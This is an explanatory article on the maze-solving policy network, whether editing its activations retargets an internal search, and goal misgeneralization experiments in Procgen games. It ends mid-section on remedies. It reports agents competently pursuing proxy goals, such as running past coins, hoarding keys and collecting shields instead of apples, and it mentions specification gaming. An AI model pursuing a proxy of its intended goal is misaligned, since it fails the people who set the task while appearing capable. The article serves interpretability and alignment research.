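# Redirecting maze-solving neural networks by editing their goal activations

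## What is the maze task, and what kind of network solves it?

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a trained neural network that moves a simulated mouse through a maze. When they set one of 32,768 intermediate values to +5.5 while the network was running, the mouse often walked towards the matching spot in the maze instead of to the cheese.

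The edit looks like a change of goal, but it could work in two different ways. The network might contain a search procedure, which generates possible courses of action and compares where they lead, and the edit might give that procedure a new destination. Or training might have produced a narrower rule that converts a goal location and the current situation directly into a move, without comparing possible outcomes, and the edit might simply change the location that goes into the rule. The mouse would end up in the same place either way, so it isn't obvious which of these a successful edit is evidence for. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to control AI systems by editing their internals. A general search procedure would accept many kinds of goal, so whoever found its input could point it at almost anything, whereas a rule learned for cheese may work only for places that resemble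 the ones in training.

### The maze

Maze is one of 16 simple video games in the Procgen benchmark, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built to test whether game-playing agents learn skills or memorise levels. A program generates every level at random. The board always measures 25×25 squares, but the playable maze can be anything from 3×3 up to the full board, and walls fill the remainder. A 3×3 maze has 11 squares of wall on each side, in the example that TurnTrout (2023), in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, gives. (TurnTrout is the online name of Alex Turner, who supervised the maze project.)

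The mouse starts in the bottom-left square of the playable part. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. The only reward is +10 for reaching the single piece of cheese, which ends the episode.

The network's only input is a 64×64 colour image of the whole board (12,288 numbers). Each maze square is about 2.6 pixels wide and high, so the mouse and the cheese show almost no detail. The image does not scroll with the mouse, so each position in it always corresponds to the same place on the board.

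Procgen generates its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every cell walled off from its neighbours. It checks the walls one at a time and removes a wall only if no route yet joins the cells on its two sides. The finished maze therefore has no loops, and exactly one shortest path runs between any two squares. A wrong turn always leads to a dead end, so the mouse has to go back the way it came.

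### How the agent learned

In reinforcement learning, a network takes actions and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The network is never shown the correct moves. The result here is a policy network, which takes an observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. The mouse's move is a random draw from those probabilities, so two runs through the same maze can differ.

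The agent is trained to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards, in which a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^t. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), who trained the agent for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set γ to 0.999. Cheese 100 steps away is then worth 10 × 0.999^100, or about 9.05, compared with 10 for cheese right in front of the mouse. This gives the agent a slight incentive to take short routes.

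Their training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). It trains the policy alongside a second output, the value function, which estimates how much discounted reward is still to come. When an action turns out better than that estimate, its advantage *A* is positive and PPO raises its probability; when it turns out worse, PPO lowers it. To stop any one update from going too far, PPO maximises

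min( *rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A* ),

where *r* is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With ε at 0.2, as here, an action that had probability 0.5 and a positive advantage brings no further credit once its probability passes 0.6. The value function has no say in the mouse's moves after training.

Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents on this benchmark needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones, so this agent's skill is unlikely to come from memorising routes.

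Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze-solving networks. During training, the cheese for network number *n* was always in the top-right *n*×*n* squares of the maze. Most of the research concerns the network with *n* = 5. In new mazes where the cheese can be anywhere, that network sometimes navigates competently to the top-right region instead of to the cheese, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

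To study this behaviour, researchers look at the decision square, where the path from the start to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. Because the maze has no loops, the two paths never meet again. Some mazes have no decision square, for instance when the cheese lies on the way to the corner. The mouse then picks up the cheese in passing, so researchers can't tell from its route whether the cheese or the corner attracted it.

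### The network

The design comes from *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper on training a single agent for many tasks. It is still a common choice for agents that work from images, and *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) uses it as a baseline. Langosco and colleagues left out the original's memory component, so the maze network computes each move from the current image alone and cannot carry a plan over from one step to the next.

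The network has about 3.5 million parameters, most of them weights, which are set during training and then stay the same from image to image. An activation is a number the network computes while processing an image, so it depends on the image. The edit described at the start of this section changes an activation but no weights.

The network does most of its computation in 15 convolutional layers. The activations in each layer form a stack of two-dimensional grids called channels, each laid out like a coarse map of the image. To compute one value in a channel, the layer takes the 3×3 patch around the same position in every channel of the previous layer, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results and a constant. It uses the same weights and constant at every position, so in the first layer, where the input has three colour channels, each new channel needs only 27 weights and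 one constant.

Because the weights are shared in this way, a channel that produces high values over cheese in one part of the board will do much the same when the cheese is elsewhere. The network can still tell places apart. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) note in *Impoola* that convolutional layers can pick up absolute position from the padding at the edges of the image.

The 15 layers form three blocks with the same internal order:

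1. A convolution.
2. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood and moves two positions at a time, so that the grid shrinks to half its width and height.
3. Two residual blocks, each with two further convolutions.

A residual block applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, followed by a convolution, another ReLU and another convolution. Without the ReLUs, consecutive convolutions would amount to one larger linear operation. The block then adds its original input to the result, a step called residual addition. If the input is *x* and the convolutions compute *F*(*x*), the output is *x* + *F*(*x*), so the input passes through unchanged and the convolutions add a correction to it. Since no ReLU directly follows the addition, the output can contain negative numbers.

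The grids shrink from 64×64 to 32×32, then 16×16, then 8×8. After the third block, the network flattens the result into a list of 8,192 numbers and passes it to a dense layer, in which every output depends on every input. Two small dense layers follow, one for the action probabilities and one for the value estimate. The dense layers hold a large share of the parameters. In a version of the network half as wide, Trumpp and colleagues count 72.75% of all parameters in the first dense layer. The first dense layer also has separate weights for each position on the final grid, so it can treat the top-right of the board differently from the bottom-left without relying on the padding.

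All games in the Procgen benchmark share a set of 15 actions, so the network has 15 outputs, although the maze game has only five moves, including doing nothing. Several outputs therefore produce the same move, with seven for doing nothing, and researchers add up the probabilities for each move.

The layer that Mini and colleagues edit is about halfway through the network, just after the residual addition in the first residual block of the second block. Eight convolutions come before it and seven after. It has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 activations in total. Each activation corresponds to a patch of the 25×25 board about one and a half maze squares wide, so the activation grid does not line up neatly with the maze squares.

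### How much of the maze one activation can reflect

An activation's receptive field is the part of the input image that can affect it. For the edited layer, the field can be calculated by hand. Every convolution and pooling step covers a window three positions wide, which extends the field by one position on each side. Positions start one pixel apart, and each pooling step doubles the spacing, so later layers widen the field faster.

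| Stage | Grid | Pixels between neighbours | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 64×64 | 1 | 1 |
| Block 1, convolution | 64×64 | 1 | 3 |
| Block 1, pooling | 32×32 | 2 | 5 |
| Block 1, four residual convolutions | 32×32 | 2 | 21 |
| Block 2, convolution | 32×32 | 2 | 25 |
| Block 2, pooling | 16×16 | 4 | 29 |
| Block 2, first residual block (edited layer) | 16×16 | 4 | 45 |

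The field is 45 pixels wide, in an image 64 pixels wide. That is a width of between 17 and 18 squares on the board, or a little under nine in each direction from the centre. A pixel in the top-left corner of the image can affect only 36 of the 256 activations in a channel at this layer. These are upper limits, and pixels near the edge of a field may have very little influence in practice.

In a full-size maze, then, no activation at the edited layer can depend on both the bottom-left and the top-right corner. If the cheese is in one and the mouse is in the other, no single activation there can reflect both positions, let alone the whole route between them. Only later layers can combine that information. Continuing the same arithmetic to the last convolution gives a receptive field 141 pixels wide, enough for every activation there to depend on the entire image. Small mazes don't have this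 restriction, because a maze up to about 17 squares across fits inside the receptive field of an activation near the middle of the edited layer.

### How to read an arrow plot

Watching the mouse run is a poor way to study the policy, since each run is random and covers only some of the squares. Mini and colleagues draw the whole policy at once instead. They place the mouse on each open square in turn, run the network, and summarise the resulting probabilities as an arrow with the components

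*x* = P(right) − P(left) and *y* = P(up) − P(down).

*Maze-solving agents* (Turner, 2023) gives an example with probabilities of 0.7 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.03 for up, 0.07 for down and 0.1 for doing nothing. The arrow then extends 0.6 to the right and 0.04 down, so the mouse will most likely go right. Because the network has no memory, the arrow on a square is the same however the mouse got there, and a reader can trace a likely route by following the arrows from the bottom left.

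A long arrow means a strong preference for one direction. Short arrows are harder to interpret, as Turner, Mini and colleagues note in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), the blog post that preceded the paper. Describing a choice among five actions takes four independent numbers, and an arrow has only two. If a square has no visible arrow, the mouse might stand still there, or it might go left half the time and right the other half. This matters most at a decision square. An even split between cheese and corner produces no arrow if the two branches leave in opposite directions, but it produces a clear diagonal arrow pointing into a wall if one branch goes up and the other right. Mini and colleagues use the action probabilities themselves for exact comparisons at decision squares.

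To show what an edit does, they draw the plot with and without it and subtract one set of arrows from the other. Squares where the edit made no difference are blank, and the remaining arrows show where and in which direction it changed the mouse's behaviour.

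## What would show that a network searches for its goal?

The idea of steering an AI system by changing the destination of its internal search is a little older than the maze experiments. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, offered it as a simple baseline for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. His plan has three steps:

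1. Find the concept inside the system that corresponds to the desired target, for example "what the user intends".
2. Find the system's search process.
3. Set the input of that process to the concept.

Wentworth calls this "just retarget the search". It assumes that the system has learned a usable concept of the target and that training has produced a general-purpose search. If both hold, the plan eliminates goal misgeneralization, the problem that the maze agent shows on a small scale. It doesn't help anyone choose the right target, and Wentworth doubts that it is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. But retargeting is still the last step in *The Plan* (2025), his yearly research update.

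### Why training might produce a search

Wentworth's follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), defines a general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. Wentworth did not mean generating whole plans more or less at random and throwing out the bad ones, as many readers had assumed. People can evidently do general-purpose search. His example is a man called Benito, whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party.

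Wentworth illustrates how people search with the example of planning a trip to the grocery store. A busy person checks the calendar first, because free time is scarce, and then picks a shop near where they will be. Choosing a time rules out a huge number of plans and leaves a smaller problem, which they can solve the same way. A search that can call itself on subproblems is useful to a system that faces many of them, which is part of why Wentworth expects to find one.

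Another reason concerns heuristics, the rules of thumb that tell a search where to look first. Wentworth argues that a system can generate them for a wide variety of goals by relaxing the problem, which means dropping some of its constraints and solving the easier version. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the goal. Here is a maze small enough to check by hand, with lines for open passages:

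```
A - B - C
|   |   |
D   E   F
|   |   |
G   H   I
```

The mouse starts at G. A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm, gives each square it could explore next a score

*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is an estimate of the steps remaining. It explores the square with the lowest score first. With the cheese at H, the only real choice comes at B. In a straight line, E is 1 unit from H and C is about 2.2, so A* correctly tries E first. With the cheese at I, the same formula gives new estimates without any new learning. This time they mislead a little, because E is closer to I than C is, although the way to I runs through C. A* tries E first, wastes some effort and still finds the route. The heuristic suits mazes in general and works wherever the cheese is.

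Wentworth also argues that training favours procedures that need few parameters. The remaining parameters can then take many values without changing the behaviour, so training is more likely to find a setting that works. Ivan Vendrov doubted this in a reply under the follow-up. If so many parameters were free to vary, he wrote, developers should be able to shrink a large language model 10 to 100 times, but performance drops badly after about a factor of two. The argument about relaxation did make him expect A*-like procedures more than before. He thought the argument from subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same weights repeatedly. The maze network runs each layer once per move, so on Vendrov's view that argument gives little reason to expect a search inside it.

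### Heuristics tuned to one goal

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the original post, doubted that trained systems would contain a search that anyone could retarget, since heuristics need so much less computation. A model that can perform 10^15 arithmetic operations cannot consider 10^100 plans. It might consider ten, or a million, but then most of the optimization happens in generating those particular plans. Changing the criterion for choosing among them may achieve little if they all serve the old goal.

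Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be describing brute force, and pointed to A* as a search that uses heuristics. Shah answered that the heuristics in A* are specific to the setting and the goal, so changing the goal requires changing the heuristics too.

Suppose training in the small maze always put the cheese at H, and the network learned the exact number of steps from every square to H. Someone then changes the goal to I without updating those estimates. B, E and H all score 5 (E is 4 steps from the start and 1 from H), while C scores 4 + 3 = 7, so the search goes to H before it tries C. In a maze of nine squares, this means exploring only two squares unnecessarily, but in a problem with 10^100 possible plans, the search might never reach a good one.

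Wentworth pointed out that heuristics that come from relaxation avoid this difficulty because they take the new goal into account automatically. Shah then realised that the two of them might be imagining different systems, and described both. The first is a single large search with one built-in goal. Shah saw no reason for training to keep its heuristics general, since they only have to work for that goal. The second works out subgoals and passes them to a search subroutine, which Wentworth said was roughly what he had in mind. Shah was puzzled about what retargeting this system would involve, because it already keeps giving the subroutine new goals. Wentworth proposed changing only the outermost call, so that the search could still generate subproblems on the way to the new goal.

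Shah accepted this as a plausible design. He saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, and he conceded that his efficiency argument did not clearly apply, because he had not been thinking about recursion. Wentworth had conceded that the main work would be specifying the problem, and possibly the subgoals and heuristics too.

Shah and Wentworth disagreed about what training is likely to produce. Shah still expected systems closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role. He also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it possible, though the result would be "something quite different from a human". He conceded that people mostly rely on stored answers.

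Another commenter, Mark Xu, illustrated the point about heuristics with the chess engine Stockfish. It searches, but specialised heuristics for winning make the search fast. To make it maximise its number of pawns instead, someone could keep the search but would have to replace nearly everything else that makes it strong, including its table of solved endgames. A commenter replying to Xu agreed that training favours specialisation, but argued that specialised systems would not be the generally capable ones that pose most of the risk. That may be right about future systems, but the maze network was trained on one task with one kind of reward, so Shah and Xu would expect it to have specialised heuristics.

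### Three meanings of "retargetable"

Part of the difficulty is that "retargetable" can refer to three properties, and a network can have one without the others:

- **A goal variable.** Some quantity inside the network stands for the goal, and changing it changes the behaviour to match.
- **Comparison of futures.** The network works out where different courses of action lead and chooses among them.
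- **Generality.** The same machinery serves many kinds of goal.

When researchers edit an activation to pick a spot and the mouse walks towards it, the network appears to have a goal variable. The other two properties need separate evidence.

A formal definition makes it clear how little the word can require. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider a decision procedure with an adjustable setting θ, and write *f*(*X* | θ) for the probability that it picks an outcome from the set *X*. In the simplest version of their definition, the procedure is retargetable from *A* to *B* if some fixed rearrangement φ of the settings always reverses a preference for *A*:

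if *f*(*A* | θ) > *f*(*B* | θ), then *f*(*B* | φθ) > *f*(*A* | φθ).

In one example, based on the video game Pac-Man, *A* is death by ghost and *B* is reaching a cherry or an apple. The procedure reads a number from 1 to 6 and picks death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number turns death into survival, so the procedure meets the definition even though it contains neither a model of the game nor a search.

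Stockfish compares possible futures, but its heuristics serve a single goal. A procedure can also be general without comparing options. In a comment on Wentworth's follow-up, Oliver Sourbut objected that its definition seems to cover matrix inversion, which solves a whole family of curve-fitting problems by formula, without weighing proposals against each other. Sourbut would reserve the word "search" for procedures that do weigh proposals. *Searching for Search* (2022) describes a broader version of this problem, which is that researchers have clear examples of search algorithms but no settled account of what unites them.

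*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that one can recover this model from the agent's behaviour. Such an agent could still have its knowledge of consequences built into its reactions, without comparing possible futures each time it moves.

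### A rule that can find any square in a maze

Dead-end filling is an old way of solving mazes on paper. The solver fills in every square that has only one open neighbour, unless it holds the mouse or the goal, and repeats until there is nothing left to fill.

In the small maze, with the mouse at G and the goal at H, square I is a dead end. Filling it turns F into a dead end, and filling F does the same to C. The remaining squares, G, D, A, B, E and H, form the route. With the goal at I, the rule fills H and then E, which leaves the route through C and F. The rule works for any goal square in any maze without loops, so anyone who can change the goal square can send the mouse to any square, even though the rule never predicts the result of a move or compares two routes.

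The rule cannot choose between routes when a maze has a loop. If someone opens a passage between E and F and puts the goal at H, the rule can fill only I, which leaves two routes from B to H, one with two steps and the other with four. The rule also cannot be used for a task like keeping away from a cat, because it accepts only a destination square.

Training can produce something close to this rule. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) examines a recurrent network that takes a picture of a maze and draws the solution. It was trained on small mazes without loops. On 143,000 test mazes of various sizes, many with loops, its output matched dead-end filling's 98.8% of the time, including cases where dead-end filling gives the wrong answer. *NeuralSolver* (2024) describes another recurrent maze solver that appears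 to work inwards from the dead ends.

The network does not exactly match dead-end filling. In the training mazes, the starting square always had exactly one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed more, accuracy on mazes of the training size fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved them. Even so, the network is a real example of something between a crude sense of direction and a general search, because its procedure finds a path to any destination but applies only to mazes.

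### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Including this middle possibility, there are three accounts to compare. The narrow rule in the table is a goal-conditioned heuristic. It maps the goal's location and the nearby walls to a move, and training has fitted it to goals in the training region.

| Observation | Narrow rule | Dead-end filling | General-purpose search |
|---|---|---|---|
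| Target far from the training region | Weak or unreliable effect | Success | Success |
| New kind of target, such as avoiding a cat | Failure | Failure | Success, if its input can express the target |
| Fork far from the target | Correct only when the right branch starts out towards the target | Correct | Correct |
| Edit to the network's internal map of the walls | Little change, except close to the edit | Correct new route, unless the edit creates a loop | Shortest new route |
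| More computation | No gain | Gain until no dead ends remain | Gain on hard problems |

Dead-end filling passes every test except those with new kinds of target, as long as the maze has no loops. Success at distant targets and forks would therefore be evidence against a narrow rule, but it wouldn't establish general search. Loops help to distinguish dead-end filling from general search, but Procgen's mazes have none.

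If an edit far from the training region has no effect, the network may lack a search, or the edit may not have produced an activation that the search can use as a goal. Shah's point about tuned heuristics gives another explanation, since a search could use the new target but explore the wrong parts of the maze.

Forks are informative because the direct line to the goal often points the wrong way. For a mouse at B and cheese at I, both E and C are nearer to the cheese than B is, so the direction of the cheese isn't enough to choose between them. The network has to take into account which corridor connects to I.

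Editing the internal map tests this dependence on the walls more directly, provided that researchers can first find such a map in the activations. In a maze without loops, closing a passage cuts the maze in two and opening one creates a loop, so a clean test has to do both. In the small maze, closing the passage between B and C and opening one between E and F makes the route to I go through E instead of C. If the network uses the map to choose its route, it should now go down at B, even though the image still shows the old walls. To show that the network compares futures, researchers would also need to find the candidate routes inside it, including the ones it rejects, and show that changing how it evaluates them changes its move.

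The idea of testing with more computation comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), which judges planning by behaviour. It proposed three signs of a planner: it copes with new situations, learns from relatively little data and does better with extra time to compute. Coping with new layouts is weak evidence by itself, because a plain convolutional network solved 90% of the paper's random 32×32 grids with obstacles, compared with 99% for its recurrent agent. Improving with extra time is stronger evidence. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms that an agent of this recurrent type solves more levels of the puzzle game Sokoban when it has to stand still for a few steps first.

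Maze solvers show why that evidence also needs careful interpretation. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on small mazes with 20 iterations, or passes through the same layers. The networks solved about half of a set of larger mazes, and over 70% with five more iterations. The network that Knutson and colleagues compared with dead-end filling improved far more. Trained on 9×9 images, it solved all 100 test mazes at 99×99 with 3,000 iterations. But on mazes with loops, iterations beyond the first 30 made no difference, so the extra computation helped it finish a procedure that works only on some mazes.

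The ordinary form of this test doesn't work on the maze agent, because the agent has no memory and would compute the same probabilities again if the mouse stood still.

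## What do agents learn when the reward is always in one place?

We can infer little about the maze agent's goal from its training. The cheese was always in the top-right region during training, so an agent that sought cheese and one that headed for the top right would have made mostly the same moves.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one in training. An agent can also earn little because it has lost its skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a simulated 3D world, where an agent gains reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and loses reward for visiting them in the wrong order. In training, the agent could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When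 the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. It showed goal misgeneralization when they swapped the expert for a bot that takes a wrong order. The agent followed this bot competently past the obstacles, repeatedly lost reward, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

The reward in this example was correct. An agent that misgeneralizes its goal scores badly on that reward because the training levels did too little to distinguish the intended goal from another one. In specification gaming, by contrast, the designers write down the wrong reward, and the agent scores well on it while doing something they did not want.

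Shah and colleagues also require that the agent could do the intended task with a little extra training. They do not require it to represent a goal internally or to search, so a mouse that competently walks to the wrong place could be using a narrow rule, dead-end filling or a general search.

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether a policy still acts towards a goal. It compares two explanations of a path τ:

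*p*_agent(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*), summed over rewards *R*

*p*_device(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*), summed over devices *d*

A device is a fixed rule from an observation to an action, and η is the weight each reward or device has before the path is seen. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and *p*_agent, the probability of its path under the agent explanation, is on average higher than the probability under the device explanation. The researchers tested this on a 20×20 grid. For paths that led to the goal's former location, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the paths were millions of times more probable under the agent explanation. For a policy that wandered at random until it hit a familiar route, the values were 72 and 69, which slightly favours a device. The calculation soon becomes intractable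 in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that the definition never specifies what counts as low reward.

### The coin, the cheese, the gem and the keys

Langosco and colleagues ran four main experiments with games from the Procgen benchmark. The agents had the same design and training scale as the maze agent, and each took about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor. In the basic version of each experiment, the agent never saw the altered levels before the test.

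CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

The failure rate is hard to measure because an agent that runs to the right picks up many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment at the same training scale and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple script that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The agent's small lead may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

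The value function, which estimates future reward, had learned something slightly different from the policy. Langosco and colleagues compared its output on 950 images and found that it was much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall passable, the agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the value estimate was highest just before it. So the policy had apparently learned to move right while the value function had learned to rate the wall highly, and anyone who inferred the policy's goal from the value function would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

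In the first maze experiment, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When the researchers then placed it at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They plot this result as a reward curve but don't state a failure rate in the text. The agent trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 5×5 squares behaved less consistently. Mini and colleagues found that it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time in mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner and the cheese was outside the 5×5 region.

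The second maze experiment removed position as a clue. During training, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way to it. This is a failure if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and the training levels fit both goals.

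The last game is a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only source of reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth fetching, while test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the top-right corner of the screen. Its reward was much lower than in training, but here too the paper gives a curve and no rate. Unlike the corner in the cheese maze, keys are useful for the intended goal until the agent has enough to open every chest.

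### How much variety prevents it?

Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in some of the CoinRun training levels. Doing this in only 2% of the levels greatly reduced how often the agent skipped the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further.

Shah and colleagues replicated the CoinRun result with a different training algorithm and a network that has a memory, averaging over 10 random seeds. Their agent also ran to the end of the level when the coin had always been there during training. Varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in the level. As a control, they made the coin invisible to the original agent, and its reward hardly changed. In a similar check, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than one that treats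 it as invisible. The coin may therefore have slightly attracted even an agent that had only seen it at the end of the level.

The other experiment compared maze agents trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes, from 1×1 upwards. Agents trained with larger regions earn more reward in mazes where the cheese can be anywhere, but they still use location as a proxy for the cheese until the region is quite large. Varying the position of the reward affected these agents much less than it did in CoinRun, even though the cheese moved between training mazes for every region larger than 1×1. This may be because, in a large maze, heading for the top right is a good start wherever the cheese is in the region, and only the last part of the route has to change. In CoinRun, an agent that ignores the coin can run past it and never get it.

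### Did the 5×5 agent learn a goal that fits its training?

A common explanation of goal misgeneralization is that several goals earn full reward in training and the agent happens to learn the wrong one. In a comment under the blog post by Mini and colleagues, Alex Turner objected that this explanation applies only to the 1×1 agent. Its cheese was always in the corner square, so "get the cheese" and "go to the corner" earned the same reward. The 5×5 agent still had to find the cheese after reaching the corner region, so going there was not enough to earn the reward.

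The size of the difference follows from how Procgen builds mazes. In a large maze, the top-right 5×5 block contains nine squares that are always open, plus at most eight open passages between them, because more would create a loop. A mouse walking to the corner has to cross at least five of these 17 squares, so in the worst case it would miss the cheese in the other 12. In the heat maps Mini and colleagues posted for 10,000 random mazes, the trained agent always reached the cheese when it was in the 5×5 region.

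The 5×5 agent doesn't always go to the cheese. Turner argued that it would if training selected for reward first and inductive biases (the built-in tendencies of the network and the training algorithm) only broke ties. He concluded that the agent had learned several goals that become stronger in different situations, for example near the cheese or near the corner. Shard theory calls these goals shards, and a shard need not earn full reward by itself.

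A commenter replied, "Does anyone do this?" The commenter argued that if fit to the training reward took priority, networks that memorise their training data would nearly always win, which hardly anyone predicts, so inductive biases clearly do more than break ties. The commenter therefore accepts most of what Turner says about the agent but doubts that anyone holds the view he argues against. There is some evidence, though, that the result was not obvious in advance. Langosco and colleagues describe it as somewhat surprising that their agents kept heading for the corner when the cheese was no longer always there.

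Turner argues convincingly that the 5×5 agent didn't learn "go to the corner" as its only goal, but the argument is weaker against the general idea that training doesn't determine which goal the agent learns. A policy that heads for the top right and turns towards the cheese once it is close would also earn full or nearly full reward in the 5×5 setting. It would fail only when the cheese is somewhere else, which never happened in training. The agent may well have learned something like this policy, which can be described as either two goals or one conditional rule.

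Agents also learn imperfect stand-ins for the reward in other games. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid world with monsters, where shields gave protection but no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training had given it enough information to tell the two apart, since apples earned reward and shields didn't, but preferring shields had worked well enough.

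### Colour, shape and luck

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced much of these networks' apparent tendency to follow colour more than shape in the line maze to how images reach the network. They noticed that shrinking the picture to 64×64 pixels made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. So they built a simpler 5×5 maze with no dead ends, in which both objects are always visible. Training an agent in it takes about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, which allowed them to train over 1,000 agents.

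The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed and were all trained to reach a yellow line. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. Given a yellow gem and a green line, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem. The network receives each image as three separate grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grids. An agent that had learned to find the line in the red grid would barely detect a green line but would still detect the gem. One that relied on the green grid could detect both objects. Training rewards both methods equally, so the random seed can determine which one an agent learns.

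This explanation is incomplete. With plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how it chose between the gem and the red line. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Findings about a single trained network, such as the 5×5 agent, may therefore not hold for another trained the same way.

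Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in 8×8 mazes. Their agents learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, and then had to choose between two other objects at a time. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest influence. So neither result holds for convolutional networks in general, and the way the objects are drawn probably matters a good deal.

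Each agent's choices still fit a single ranking of the objects fairly well. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach first more often. The predictions were right for 89.73% of the pairs they had left out when fitting the scores. They then trained 96 of these agents on a second object. The agents continued to value features of the first object, even when the second one did not share them. If the two objects had a feature in common, the agents learned to value the new object's other feature much less.

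### Remedies

More varied training works in these games, but designers have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that training always leaves countless features of the world fixed, and that designers often miss the relevant ones even in image classification. Other remedies are meant to work without this knowledge or to get it from another source.

Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm for what they call concept extrapolation. After normal training on CoinRun, their agent explores 50 levels with the coin moved and no reward given. The algorithm compares the new images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produces two candidate reward functions. Here, one corresponded to reaching the right-hand end of the level and the other to getting the coin. The agent can then pursue the average of the two, or a person can choose between them by looking at one picture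 for each. After that choice, the agent trains for another 100,000 steps on its own estimate of the reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that only moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Concept extrapolation, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Concept extrapolation, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The gain is real, but the best agent still misses more than a quarter of the coins. The comparison leaves out an agent trained with coins in random places, so it is hard to tell how often the agent misses because it pursues the wrong goal and how often because it dies on the way. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result hard to check.

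Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to supervise the maze agent. They paused training after two-thirds of its 75 million steps and gave GPT-4 Turbo descriptions of the agent's runs. In 80% of their queries, it pointed out that the agent could not distinguish the cheese from its location. The researchers then collected 158 runs in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, formed 1,800 pairs, and asked GPT-4 Turbo which run in each pair was better. They trained a reward model on the answers and used it in place of the game's reward for the rest of the training. The agent continued to train in the original mazes, with the cheese in the top-right region.

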